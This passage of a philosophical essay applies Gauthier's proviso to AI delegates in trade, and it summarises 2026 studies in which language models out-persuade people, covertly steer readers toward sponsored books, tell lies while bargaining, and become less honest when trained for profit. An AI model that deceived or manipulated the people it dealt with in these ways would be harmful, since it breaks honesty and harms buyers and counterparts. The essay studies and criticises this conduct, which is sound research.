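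If the duty begins with trade, the man can avoid it by not trading. To trade on a clean river, he would spend 10 of his 100 fish on hauling and then gain 5 by buying the net for 20, which would leave him with 95. He does better to keep dumping, go without the net and keep his 100. The woman then has 30 fish and no customer, which is worse for her than the unfair trade. Gauthier could reply that people who expect to deal with their neighbours for years have much more than one net to lose. That is true of many people, but it makes the victim's protection depend on having something the polluter wants, as B's did when she had only a joint venture to withhold from the man who raided her.

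### A lost field and a last spare part

The proviso permits the polluter's harm for the same reason that it lets Gauthier's farmer cultivate a plot that someone else would have used. Torek argues that it also lets that person take some of the farmer's crop. Suppose she would have harvested 80 sacks on the good plot but gets only 50 on a poorer one. She may take 30 of the farmer's sacks and pay him nothing, because that only restores what she would have had without him. If he is a bad farmer and has grown only 20, she may take them all. Gauthier would protect the crop as the effect of the farmer's labour, but Torek replies that it also results from fertile land and sunlight, which the farmer did not make.

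A delegate can cause the same kind of harm by buying something. Suppose two firms that repair old lifts both use a circuit board that nobody makes any more, and a distributor has the last three, at 40 each. One firm, Northside, has a delegate that buys all three. Northside needs two for work it has already taken on, and the third is a spare worth 60 to it. A week later the other firm needs a board that would be worth 100 to it. Without Northside, it would have bought one for 40 and gained 60, but now it gains nothing.

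Northside would have bought the same three boards even if it were the country's only repair firm, so the rival's loss is incidental to the purchase and the proviso permits it. But Torek's reply also applies here, with an odd result. The rival could take the spare from Northside's shelf, leave 40 in its place, and be no better off than if Northside did not exist. The proviso would not forbid this, although Northside would lose a part it values at 60, so a firm has to rely on property law to protect its stock.

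### Harm to avoid a loss of one's own

Hubin and Lambeth agree with Gauthier that the proviso needs its exception for people who can avoid a loss of their own only by harming others. Without it, the proviso would be too strict in cases where somebody has to lose. Torek, discussing Nozick, gives the example of several people trapped with a limited supply of air. Each shortens the others' lives by breathing, but we would hardly demand that anyone stop.

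Hubin and Lambeth object that the exception has no limit. It allows a person to do any amount of harm to others to avoid a trivial loss. Suppose Northside could have ordered its spare for 41 from another supplier that does not deal with the rival. Its delegate compares the two prices and buys the distributor's last board for 40. Northside saves 1 and the rival loses 60. The exception allows the purchase because paying 41 would have left Northside slightly worse off than if the rival did not exist.

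On page 206 of his book, Gauthier adds that those who have to worsen the situation of others to protect their own must minimise the loss they impose. Torek reports this duty, but Hubin and Lambeth leave it out of their criticism. If the other supplier also charged 40, Northside's delegate would have to order from there, because that costs Northside nothing and spares the rival a loss of 60. At 41 the duty makes no difference, because Northside has no less harmful way to avoid the loss of 1. The duty rules out needless harm but doesn't require weighing the harm to one side against the saving to the other, so the objection stands.

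Hubin and Lambeth think an adequate proviso would include a requirement of proportion, though they do not work one out. Gauthier would have found it awkward to add, because a test of proportion compares one person's utility with another's, and his theory avoids such comparisons. Firms can often compare their losses in money, so a delegate could follow a rule against costing a counterpart 60 to save its principal 1, but that rule would be an addition to the proviso.

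In a note, Hubin and Lambeth also object that the exception permits parasitism whenever the only alternative would leave the parasite worse off. This would be a serious problem for Gauthier, since the exception would then permit slavery: a slave owner who frees his slaves becomes poorer. But the wording from page 205, which Lehning quotes, applies only when one's own situation would be worsened "through interaction with that person". If we measure losses as Gauthier measures gains, against the other person's absence, the exception does not cover the slave owner. He would never have had the slaves' labour without them, so giving it up does not count as worsening his situation. On this reading, people may harm others only to get back to where they would have been without them.

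### The rival comes back to buy

Northside's delegate now has a spare board, and the rival's delegate cannot get one anywhere else. The board is worth 60 to Northside and 100 to the rival, so Gauthier's concession rule sets the price at 80. Northside gets 80 for a board worth 60 to it, which leaves it 20 better off than it would be without the rival. The rival also gains 20, but it would have gained 60 without Northside.

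Northside might compare itself to the farmer who sells milk to the woman whose field he took. But she might have wanted milk whatever had happened to the field, whereas the rival would not have needed Northside's spare if the distributor had had a board left, and it would certainly not have paid 80. Northside caused the shortage innocently and is now profiting from it, like the polluter who buys a net from his hungry neighbour. At 80, the sale breaks the proviso. (It would not if some third firm had been about to buy the boards anyway, because then the rival would have lost nothing through Northside's existence.)

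At a price of 60, Northside gets exactly what the spare is worth to it, so it gains nothing from the rival's existence. The rival gains 40, which is 20 less than it would have had. A price of 40 would fully compensate the rival, but Northside would then lose 20 by dealing with it, and the own-loss exception excuses Northside from taking that loss. So 60 is the highest price the proviso permits.

This result is uncomfortable because the proviso allows Northside to keep the board and leave the rival with nothing, but not to sell it for 80 and leave the rival with 20, although both firms would prefer that sale to no sale. At 60, Northside has no particular reason to sell. It might still sell if it expects to need a part from the rival one day, but the proviso does not require it to.

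### Buying in order to weaken a rival

Suppose the distributor has one board left and Northside has no use for it. Northside's delegate buys it for 40 because it expects the rival to need one. With no other buyer in sight, the board is worth nothing to Northside when the delegates bargain, and the concession rule gives a price of 50. Northside makes 10 that it would not have made without the rival, which pays 10 more than it would have without Northside. Ticket touts do the same, and the proviso plainly forbids it, so the highest permissible price here is 40.

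But a firm can also buy the board to keep the rival from getting it. Suppose both firms want the same customer, whose job would bring in 100, and the customer prefers the rival. Northside could do the job with an old board it already has, but its delegate buys the last board for sale for 40 and locks it away. The rival can't do the work, so the customer comes to Northside, which earns 60 after paying for the board. If the rival had never existed, Northside would have had the customer without buying the extra board, and would have earned 100.

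By the absence test, Northside has only recovered part of what it would have lost through the rival's presence. It has not bettered its situation through the rival, so the proviso allows this. The duty to minimise harm would require a less harmful method if one served Northside equally well. Where hoarding the board would also lose the rival other jobs, one such method would be a discount of 40 for the customer. If no such method exists, Northside may hoard.

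| What Northside does | Does it buy because of the rival? | Northside, compared with the rival's absence | Rival, compared with Northside's absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a spare and keeps it | No | The same | 60 worse off |
| Buys a spare and later sells it for 80 | No | 20 better off | 40 worse off |
| Buys a board only to resell it for 50 | Yes | 10 better off | 10 worse off |
| Buys a board only to lock it away | Yes | 40 worse off | 60 worse off |

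The tests of purpose and gain therefore give different results in two of these cases. Judged by Northside's reason for buying the board, hoarding looks worst, and a firm that bought a spare in good faith seems entitled to sell it for whatever it can get. Judged by whether Northside is better off than it would be without the rival, the sale at 80 is a breach and the hoarding is not.

Gauthier's definitions favour the test of gain, since he defines bettering and worsening entirely by comparison with somebody's absence. His word "incidental" might suggest a test of purpose, but the farmer's harm is incidental on either test. A test of purpose would at least rule out the hoarder's conduct. But it would need a further distinction to avoid ruling out ordinary competition too, because a firm that cuts prices to win a rival's customers may also be doing something it would never do if the rival did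 not exist.

Competition raises a separate problem for the test of gain. Hubin and Lambeth describe two farmers in one valley, Old McDonald, who does well, and Young McDougal, who does badly. Each would most like to be the better of two farmers, next the only farmer, and last the worse of two. When McDonald farms as well as he can, he is better off than he would be without McDougal, and McDougal is worse off than he would be without McDonald. So McDonald has apparently broken the proviso by farming well. To farm that well without breaking it, he would have to buy McDougal's permission, which would give McDougal undeserved bargaining power.

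Gauthier excludes such cases by assuming that people take no interest in one another's interests. Hubin and Lambeth answer that anyone who cares about gain should care about competitive advantage, because having more wealth or strength than others makes further gains more likely. This describes firms well. Northside can be indifferent to how its rival fares and still make money from the rival's weakness, so the assumption would not exclude cases like the resale.

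For an AI delegate, purpose is harder to establish than gain. Northside may have told its delegate only to increase profits, and the delegate may have come up with the plan to hoard boards itself. The firm's instructions would then contain no hostile intention. The test of gain requires two figures that a selling delegate could have, namely what its principal paid for the board and what the board is worth to its principal. In the examples above, the highest permissible price is the larger of the two. But the delegate must also know that its principal caused the shortage. If another delegate bought the boards, the selling delegate may know only that the rival has no other supplier.

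## Manipulation that changes what the other side wants

Northside and its rival each knew what a circuit board was worth to them, and neither delegate could do much to change that. A delegate that bargains with a person can also try to make him want the goods more. If it succeeds, he pays a higher price willingly and thinks he has done well. The proviso is poorly suited to gains of this kind, because Gauthier judges how well people have done by whether they get what they prefer, and the delegate has changed what they prefer.

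### Manny and his children

Hubin and Lambeth show the problem with an imaginary father called Manny. He loves his children "after a fashion" and would never better his own situation by worsening theirs. But he raises them like bonsai trees. While they are young, he stunts their intellectual and social development and uses sophisticated psychological and neurophysiological techniques to make them want only to serve him. They wait on him until he dies, then have nothing left to live for and waste away.

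Manny is clearly better off than he would be without his children. To break the proviso, he must also have left them worse off than they would be without him. Gauthier measures this by utility, which depends on what a person prefers, whether or not it is good for her. The children prefer serving Manny to anything else, and they can do so because he is there. By this measure he has not worsened their situation, so the proviso permits what he did. Hubin and Lambeth conclude that the proviso is too weak, because it treats a parasite and his victims as if they benefited each other.

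An obvious objection is that without Manny the children would have wanted other things. Suppose he had left when they were born and an aunt had brought them up. They would have wanted friends, work and homes of their own, and would have got some of these. A life spent waiting on Manny is dreadful by those preferences, but the preferences he gave them make life with the aunt dreadful too, because he isn't in it. We can't settle the matter by asking which life satisfies its own preferences more fully, because Gauthier's utility scale ranks outcomes by one set of preferences and gives no way to compare satisfaction between two sets. We have to pick one set, and the absence test includes no rule for doing so.

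Gauthier could try to exclude this case by appealing to his assumption that people take no interest in one another's interests, since Manny's children care about little except Manny's interests. But that assumption would not exclude a case in which Manny trains them to love polishing silver and leaves his silver lying about. They would then serve him without taking any interest in him.

Gauthier could also accept the result. He says that he trusts "theory rather than intuition", so he might not mind that most people find Manny appalling. Hubin and Lambeth answer that their cases also cast doubt on whether rational people would bind themselves to Gauthier's principles. Manny's case gives fairly good grounds for that doubt, because someone who knows that another person might remake her wishes has a reason, based on her present wishes, to reject a rule that allows it.

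In *McDonald and McDougal, Pride and Gain, and Justice*, named for Hubin and Lambeth's two rival farmers, Narveson (1988) took up the criticism of theirs that he thought most crucial. Manny is the more troubling case for AI delegates, because a delegate that sells to people spends most of its time talking to them.

### A buyer who comes to want the bicycle more

In the bicycle sale, limits of 30 for the seller and 70 for the buyer gave a price of 50. Suppose the seller's delegate chats with the buyer before they discuss money, and the buyer comes to want the bicycle so much more that he would pay up to 130. The delegate has not threatened him or told him anything false. The two sides can now gain 100 between them, and the rule sets the price at 80.

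The buyer gains 50 if the sale is judged by his new preferences, but loses 10 if it is judged by his old ones, because he paid 80 for something worth 70 to him. If the seller did not exist, he would have kept his money and gained nothing. The sale therefore breaches the proviso under his old preferences, since the seller gains 50 from a deal that leaves him worse off than he would be without her. Under his new preferences, the sale is a very good deal for both of them.

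| The most the buyer will pay after the chat | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain by his new preferences | Buyer's gain by his old preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (no effect) | 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 65 | 35 | 35 | 5 |
| 110 | 70 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 130 | 80 | 50 | 50 | −10 |

Even if we count only the old preferences, the proviso does not forbid the sale until the delegate has pushed the buyer's valuation past 110. A delegate that stops at 100 takes 15 of the 20 the buyer would otherwise have gained, but leaves him 5 better off than if the seller did not exist.

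This is because the proviso protects the baseline, which this kind of persuasion does not change. If the talks fail, the seller still has her bicycle and the buyer still has his money. The delegate has changed how much the buyer stands to gain by agreeing, and the concession rule takes that gain as given.

The result is different when the delegate turns the buyer against his alternatives. The shop down the road sells an equally good bicycle for 40, which brought the seller's price down to 35. Suppose the seller's delegate now puts the buyer off the shop's bicycle so much that he wouldn't take it for free. The seller's price goes back up to 50. By his old preferences, the buyer gains 20, but without the seller he would have gone to the shop and gained 30. By those preferences, she has broken the proviso, even though she charges only 50 and he gains more than the buyer who paid 65.

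### Measuring by the preferences he had before

Counting the preferences people held before the contact would at least settle the case of the sale at 80. It also fits the way many of us would describe the buyer, as someone who was willing to pay 70 and ended up paying 80.

The rule doesn't help Manny's children much, because they had hardly any preferences before he began influencing them. It also counts a lot of harmless influence as a violation. A man who takes piano lessons as a favour to his wife may come to love the piano. Judged by his original preferences, he has paid for hours he would rather have spent in the garden. The teacher is better off and he is worse off, so under this rule her good teaching violates the proviso.

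We can deal with some of these cases by separating tastes from beliefs. The most a buyer will pay depends on what he cares about and on what he thinks the bicycle will do for him. Suppose he has always wanted a cheap way to get to work, and the delegate tells him truthfully that this bicycle folds and that his train company carries folding bicycles free. His limit may well rise to 130 without any change in his tastes. If we judge by his earlier tastes and the true information, the bicycle is worth 130 to him and he gains 50. That is the right answer for an honest sale, but it doesn't resolve the piano teacher's case.

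Counting earlier preferences also raises the question of how far back to go. Hubin and Lambeth imagine someone who makes an arrow tip from obsidian partly because he enjoys flouting an extinct religious sect that held the stone sacred. If preferences count no matter when people held them, he betters himself by worsening the situation of people who died long ago, yet Hubin and Lambeth think he does nothing wrong.

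The buyer is still alive, and he may have held his old preferences only an hour ago, so he has a stronger claim than the sect. But suppose the delegate chats with him every week for a year before it mentions a bicycle. During that year he also changes jobs, makes friends and reads books. The preferences that kept him from paying more than 70 are then a year old, and nobody can say how much of the change since then came from the delegate.

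### Gauthier's own requirement

In the second chapter of *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier counts only considered preferences, those that hold up under experience and reflection. Crawl Across the Ocean's *19. Morals By Agreement* (2009), a blog post about that chapter, describes how a choice can fail this test. Someone may be misinformed, like a person who drinks a glass of wine without knowing it contains poison. He may lack experience, and order a poor wine because he has never tried the one that would suit his dinner. Or he may agree to something in haste and regret it at once.

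Gauthier can therefore answer the bicycle case without a new principle. If the buyer's enthusiasm would fade within a week of riding, 130 was never his considered valuation. Had he thought about it properly, he would still have valued the bicycle at 70, so he has lost 10 and the seller has broken the proviso. A seller could test this by letting buyers return the bicycle after a week for a full refund.

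Gauthier can also say that Manny's children lack the experience and the ability to reflect that considered preferences require. But then we need to know what their considered preferences would be. We could imagine giving them books, travel and time to think while leaving the effects of Manny's techniques in place. If the techniques are good enough, the children will still want to serve him after thinking it over. Or we could imagine them without the techniques, which takes us back to the aunt and to the choice between two sets of preferences.

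Gauthier's requirement tests whether a preference lasts, regardless of where it came from, so it catches clumsy manipulation but misses the thorough kind. It also puts no limit on what people may prefer. Gauthier thinks that someone who has never considered the future chooses irrationally, but that a person may rationally ignore it after reflection. In the passage the post quotes, he writes that "this reflective heedlessness is not irrational on our view". So if the delegate persuades the buyer to stop worrying about next month's rent, and the buyer still doesn't worry after thinking it over, then by Gauthier's test he values the bicycle at 130.

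People don't always want what they say they want, either. Gauthier looks at both what people do and what they say, and expects the two to agree in a considered preference. But the buyer might pay 80 and tell everyone the next day that no bicycle is worth more than 70. *Practical Rationality and Preference*, a review of a book of essays for Gauthier, describes the view that when words and actions conflict like this, neither has priority and there is no answer about what rationality requires. If so, there is also no answer about whether the seller has worsened the buyer's situation.

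Gauthier had another reason to think people would leave one another's judgment alone. He argued that anyone who wants to cooperate needs reliable partners, and so has an interest in their being at least minimally rational. He was answering Mary Gibson, whose argument Ripstein (1989) recounts in *Gauthier's Liberal Individual*. She argued that rational people have an interest in undermining each other's rationality, since they can profit from other people's weaknesses, and pointed to advertising and the way society brings people up.

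Ripstein observes that this gives nobody an interest in what those partners prefer. Manny uses this gap, since his children are as reliable as a master could want. The seller likewise needs a buyer rational enough to keep an appointment and pay, and she does better if he also wants the bicycle too much.

### Where ordinary persuasion ends

Most people would say that Manny's wrong lies in what he did to his children, whatever they ended up wanting. We would then judge the method of influence instead of asking which preferences count. It is acceptable to give someone reasons he can assess for himself, but not to damage or bypass his ability to assess them. By this standard, Manny seriously wrongs his children, while the piano teacher does nothing wrong.

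A rule about methods is the most promising of the repairs, but it uses a moral idea that the proviso doesn't contain. The proviso concerns how people end up compared with how they would have fared in somebody's absence. Under a rule about methods, it would be wrong for a delegate to wear down a tired buyer with messages at midnight, even if he paid 65 and was still 5 better off than without the seller.

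Gauthier might try to derive the rule from agreement. Everyone who sells things also buys things, and by their present preferences they all stand to lose if others can remake those preferences at will, so they would have a reason to accept a ban. But this ban would be the result of a bargain, and Gauthier needs it to be in place before bargaining starts. The argument also doesn't protect children who never had any other preferences on which to base an objection.

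The rule is also hard to apply to ordinary selling. A delegate that mentions the folding frame is giving a reason. Asking the buyer to picture himself riding along the river on a spring morning isn't giving him much of a reason, but every decent salesman does this and it would be absurd to forbid it. Sending midnight messages to an exhausted man is unacceptable. The hardest case is an AI delegate that gives only reasons but gives them far faster than anyone could think about them, which is roughly how the most persuasive language models seem to work.

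### Experiments on AI persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or a language model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which partner they had. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the effect of a chat about something unrelated to politics.

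The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the models moved people 4.6 points more than that. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm did slightly worse than the debaters. After 43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the models still moved people 4.1 points more than they did.

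The lead seems to have come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. The models did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers held them to human length and speed. At full speed, the models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or more than two a minute in a conversation of typical length. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when a partner was making inaccurate ones.

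These results are a problem for a rule about methods of persuasion, because a delegate can bypass a buyer's judgment using only factual claims. A buyer who gets more than two claims a minute can't weigh them all, and the delegate would still look blameless in a transcript. A rule would have to limit the pace of claims as well as their content. The experiment suggests that this could work, since slowing the models down removed their advantage over the coached debaters.

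The first three experiments measured attitudes, which combine beliefs with preferences. Someone who comes to support a policy may have changed their mind about its effects, about what matters, or about both, and a single rating can't show which. The fourth measured behaviour. People talked with either a canvasser or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told the model to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, so it may have worked largely by changing people's beliefs.

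Hackenburg and colleagues also went back to their participants in September 2026, which is a closer test of whether the new attitudes were considered ones. Among those who answered again, the models' effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the donation experiment got another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

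People may forget a good argument, so a change of mind that fades has not necessarily failed on reflection. Still, the conversations seem to have changed one decision about a donation without creating lasting donors. A wish for a bicycle may not fade at the same rate as a political opinion, but if it did, the buyer's limit would fall from 130 to a little under 80 within the year, and the bicycle would be worth slightly less to him than the 80 he paid.

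Hackenburg and colleagues note that £1 is a small stake and that experienced salespeople or negotiators might do better than the people they tested. Their participants were also volunteers in paid online studies who had agreed to sit through a conversation, whereas a buyer can walk away from a delegate that talks too much.

### Steering people towards sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment closer to a sale. The researchers asked 2,012 American readers of e-books to choose a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. They had secretly chosen a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page that put the sponsored books at the top, and others talked to one of five leading language models.

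| How the sponsored books were promoted | Share who chose one |
|---|---|
| Top of the search results | 22.4% |
| Shown first by a chatbot, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

Talking to a chatbot had little effect by itself, but telling the chatbot to persuade had a very large effect. The labels hardly helped, and the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes disclosure will separate fair persuasion from unfair. When the models hid their purpose, fewer than 15% of people reported noticing any bias.

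Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people really wanted the books they had chosen by letting them keep the book or swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups, so people steered by a chatbot valued their books about as much as people who had used the search page. The researchers then revealed the sponsorship and let everyone choose again. In each of the three groups that had faced active persuasion, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or very roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Among people who had used the search page, the share fell by 1.2 points, which was not significant.

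The researchers conclude that the models produced genuine conviction. That seems a little strong, since most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average. The swap measures preference through behaviour, but at only one price, so it can't show how much more anyone would have paid. It suggests that the steering did most readers very little harm. If someone is as happy with the sponsored book as he would have been with another, the company that steered him has gained without worsening his situation, and the proviso permits the steering even if he never finds out. The likeliest victims are the readers who gave up their book on learning about the sponsorship, because their preference depended on not knowing about it.

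The models praised the sponsored books lavishly, but warnings about the other books and flat descriptions of them best predicted success. These are only correlations, because each model chose its tactics during the conversation. If those tactics caused the success, the models succeeded largely by disparaging the alternatives, as the seller's delegate did with the shop's bicycle. This kind of persuasion most easily breaks the proviso when judged by the buyer's earlier preferences.

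Participants in Salvi and colleagues' experiment never bargained over a price, so the results can't show whether a delegate could raise a buyer's limit from 70 to 130, or even to 75. To find out, researchers would need to record the highest price each person would pay before the conversation, right after it, and again once they had owned the item for a while. The last figure would be closest to what Gauthier means by a considered preference.

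### Persuading the buyer's delegate

A buyer who sends his own delegate may escape some of this, but sellers can influence delegates as well. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which audits sellers' influence on AI shoppers, describes an earlier experiment, ABxLab, that varied prices, ratings, product order and small textual nudges and found large, predictable shifts in what several AI shopping agents chose. These are changes in behaviour, and the proviso can be applied without settling whether a language model has preferences that could change.

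It can do so because the buyer is the one who pays and rides. Suppose he tells his delegate what he uses a bicycle for and leaves it to work out a limit. It would correctly have arrived at 70, but clever wording in the seller's advertisement raises the limit to 130, and the delegate buys at 80. The buyer himself still values the bicycle at 70, so he has lost 10 by the only preferences he has, and the seller has broken the proviso as it stands. A seller who manipulates a delegate is therefore easier to condemn than one who manipulates a person, although the money lost is the same. The proviso still allows her to raise the delegate's limit as far as 110.

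Sellers may have their own reasons to want a stricter rule. *A Cue's Hidden Price* also describes research in which specially written web pages made AI search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit its competitors'. As more sellers did this, the assistants recommended everyone's products less often. This situation resembles the prisoner's dilemma from which Gauthier started. Self-interested sellers could therefore agree to stop without caring about the buyers, provided they could tell who was keeping the agreement.

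## Lies and hidden facts in sales between language models

A seller can also raise the price by misleading the buyer about the facts, without changing what he wants. She may tell him that the bicycle is worth 66 to her when she would take 30, or keep quiet about a crack in the frame. The proviso forbids some of these deceptions and permits others that most people would think just as dishonest. Three groups of researchers published experiments in 2026 on how language models mislead each other when they bargain and what they gain by it. The experiments deal with hidden limits and hidden demand, but none involves a seller who conceals a defect, which is the case that matters most for the proviso.

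### Haggling over groceries

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had language models haggle over groceries such as rice, bread and tinned tuna. One copy of a model played the buyer and another the seller. In each of up to six rounds, both sent a message and named a price at the same time. As soon as the buyer's bid matched or exceeded the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint of the two.

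The researchers drew each side's reservation price at random, with the buyer's always higher, so that every sale could benefit both sides. They told each model that if the talks failed, it could always buy or sell on the market at its reservation price. This makes the absence test easy to apply. A buyer that pays less than its reservation price has done better than it would have without this seller, whatever the seller told it.

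The researchers tested four conditions, in which both sides, neither side, only the seller or only the buyer knew the other's limit. Outside a laboratory, a seller might infer a buyer's limit from the buyer's personal data. A model that didn't know the other's limit knew the range it came from. Each of five models bargained 80 times under each condition.

GPT-5.2 then judged the transcripts, with access to both parties' true limits, rating honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. On the honesty scale, 0 meant an outright lie about one's own limit, 1 meant a misleading but technically true claim, and 2 meant withholding anything that would be disadvantageous to reveal. On the credulity scale, 0 meant distrusting everything, 2 meant weighing claims critically, and 4 meant complete trust. Miceli-Barone and colleagues use words like "lying" and "believing" as metaphors, without attributing real intentions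 to the models.

| Model | Seller's share of the gain when only she knew both limits | Her honesty | Buyer's share when only he knew both limits | His honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.7% | 1.09 | 31.8% | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.1% | 1.04 | 35.1% | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 1.20 | 36.9% | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | 1.13 | 33.4% | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.7% | 1.25 | 34.5% | 1.23 |

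The better-informed side was usually misleading, and the other side was slightly too trusting, with credulity scores between 2.25 and 2.69. The better-informed side took less than half of the gain in every case, although bargaining theory predicts that it will take most of it. When both sides knew both limits, the split was close to even.

The likeliest explanation lies in the opening offers. Suppose the seller of the bicycle knows that the buyer will pay up to 70, while he knows only that her limit is somewhere between 10 and 50. She has little reason to ask for more than 70, but he can open at 10. If they meet halfway, the price is 40 and he takes three quarters of the gain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues similarly conclude that the informed side's false claims were not convincing enough to move the price, whereas the ignorant side's opening offer made no claim that anyone could doubt. (Elsewhere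 they write that the trusting side made concessions that moved the price against it, which their own figures contradict.)

A model that lied could still get a very good deal. In one trial where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that could have accepted $1.32 for a loaf of bread said it couldn't go below $2.30. The buyer, whose limit was $2.64, paid $2.30, which was 32 cents more than an even split would have cost it. The buyer was still 34 cents better off than if it had gone to the market, so the proviso permits the sale.

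The comparison between models can't show whether a model gains by lying. Each model bargained with a copy of itself, so whatever one copy gained by lying, the other lost, and every model averaged about half the available gain. The judge was also one of the five models it judged.

### Training a model to make money

To test whether pursuing profit makes a model dishonest, the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The reward was the model's share of the gain, or zero if there was no deal, with no bonus for lying.

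Models trained as buyers pushed the price down by about 45% of the available gain when only they knew both limits, and their honesty score fell by about 0.35. Models trained as sellers pushed the price up by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method, and their honesty score fell by 0.44 or 0.72. Without one adjustment to the reward, buyer honesty fell only half as much under one method.

The more aggressive of the two seller models sold at an average price slightly above the buyer's limit. Its untrained buyers had been keeping 63% of the gain, but now they lost a little on the average deal and would have done better going to the market. The seller was therefore bettering itself by worsening their situation, which the proviso forbids. A false statement can't have been the whole cause, though, because under the trading rule the price can exceed the buyer's limit only if the buyer bids above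 it, and the buyer had access to that limit. The buyer was a small model with its reasoning switched off, and a more capable one might have avoided the mistake.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained one model to bargain against itself. Prices moved in the seller's favour, and some worthwhile sales failed. With one training method, when only the buyer knew both limits, the two sides together captured 83% of the available gain, down from 90%. The messages remained bland while the offers became harsher. In one sale of salt, both sides wrote about wanting a fair price for everyone, but the seller asked $7.00 from a buyer whose limit was $6.17, and they settled on $6.50, which was still above that limit.

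This is decent evidence that training a model for profit can make it less honest without anyone intending it, though it comes from one small model selling cheap goods in single encounters. A firm that trains its own delegate to get good prices should probably expect it to become somewhat less honest too.

### Lies per message

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models bargain with one another in cases adapted from an American business school's negotiation courses. GPT-5 then counted the lies, checking what each side said against its private instructions. A lie had to be a concrete false statement, such as an invented boss who must approve the deal or a false budget figure. Vague remarks that money was tight and arithmetic errors didn't count.

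Across all the cases, Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 40 lies per 100 messages, GPT-5.2 about 34, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 32 and Grok 4 about 11. Several models had much higher rates when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23 in cases with several issues to 50 in a case where a homeowner haggles with a contractor over price, and o4-mini-high's rose from 6 to 47. Zhu and colleagues suggest that someone haggling over a single number has to rely on claims nobody can check about costs and other offers. Gemini 3 Pro's rate, however, fell from 48 to 24.

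In 3,270 deals on several issues, the side that lied more took a slightly larger share of the gain. Lying one standard deviation more was associated with a share about 1.9 percentage points larger, after the researchers adjusted for which models were bargaining. This is a correlation, and a small one. When the models bargained only over price, lying had no obvious benefit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied the most and took 42% of the gain, while GPT-5 told 29 lies per 100 messages and took 63%. When the researchers had GPT-5 write private notes and plans before each message, it told only 13 lies per 100 messages and still took 60%.

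The lie counts are rough. When eight language models judged the same transcripts for lies, their agreement was 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. GPT-5's counts correlated best with those of two human readers, at 0.755.

How often a deal left someone worse off than no deal would have matters more for the proviso. In the price-only case, this happened in fewer than 1% of any model's deals. The proviso would therefore have forbidden almost none of them, even though some of these models lied in half of their messages.

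### Buyers who understate their demand

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested a different secret, the demand for goods that a buyer plans to resell. The buyer knows whether customers will want about 80 units or about 40, while the seller thinks the two equally likely. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment. A buyer facing high demand has a reason to pretend demand is low, since a seller who thinks the buyer will earn little may accept a lower payment.

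Liang and Xu coded the reasoning behind each turn and found that high-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones in only about 14% of their turns on average. Low-demand buyers, who gain if the seller believes them, signalled their true position in about 65% of theirs. The high-demand buyers also timed their posing poorly, doing it least when they were most impatient, which is when they should in theory do it most.

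This lie is expensive to keep up, because a buyer who claims to expect few customers has to order few units. When buyers made the first offer, those with high demand asked for 78 units on average and those with low demand asked for 42, which revealed their demand to the seller. Liang and Xu found that the buyer's private information accounted for only 2% of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the gain, while the patience they assigned to each side, meaning how much a later deal was worth to it, accounted for 90%. They also ran the negotiations with numbers only, so that no model could lie in words, and found no detectable change in the split for five of their nine models.

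The clearest losses in this study came from miscalculation. The oldest models accepted many contracts on which they could expect to lose money, and 36% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations ended that way. In 109 of the 138 such contracts across all models, the buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. A seller that profits from such a contract has bettered itself through the buyer's loss, so the sale can violate the proviso even if everything the seller said was true. The proviso can also permit a sale in which the seller lied.

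### Four sales of the bicycle

As before, the bicycle is worth 30 to the seller and would be worth 70 to the buyer if it were sound.

In the first sale the item is sound, but the seller hides her limit by telling the buyer that it is worth 66 to her. It is worth 70 to him. He believes her and offers the midpoint, so she gets 68 and he gains 2. If he had known her true limit, they would have settled at 50 and he would have gained 20.

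In the second sale, the frame has a crack under the paint, so the bicycle is worth only 20 to him. She doesn't mention the crack and charges 50, so he loses 30. If she had told him, no price would have suited them both, because the cracked bicycle is worth more to her than to him.

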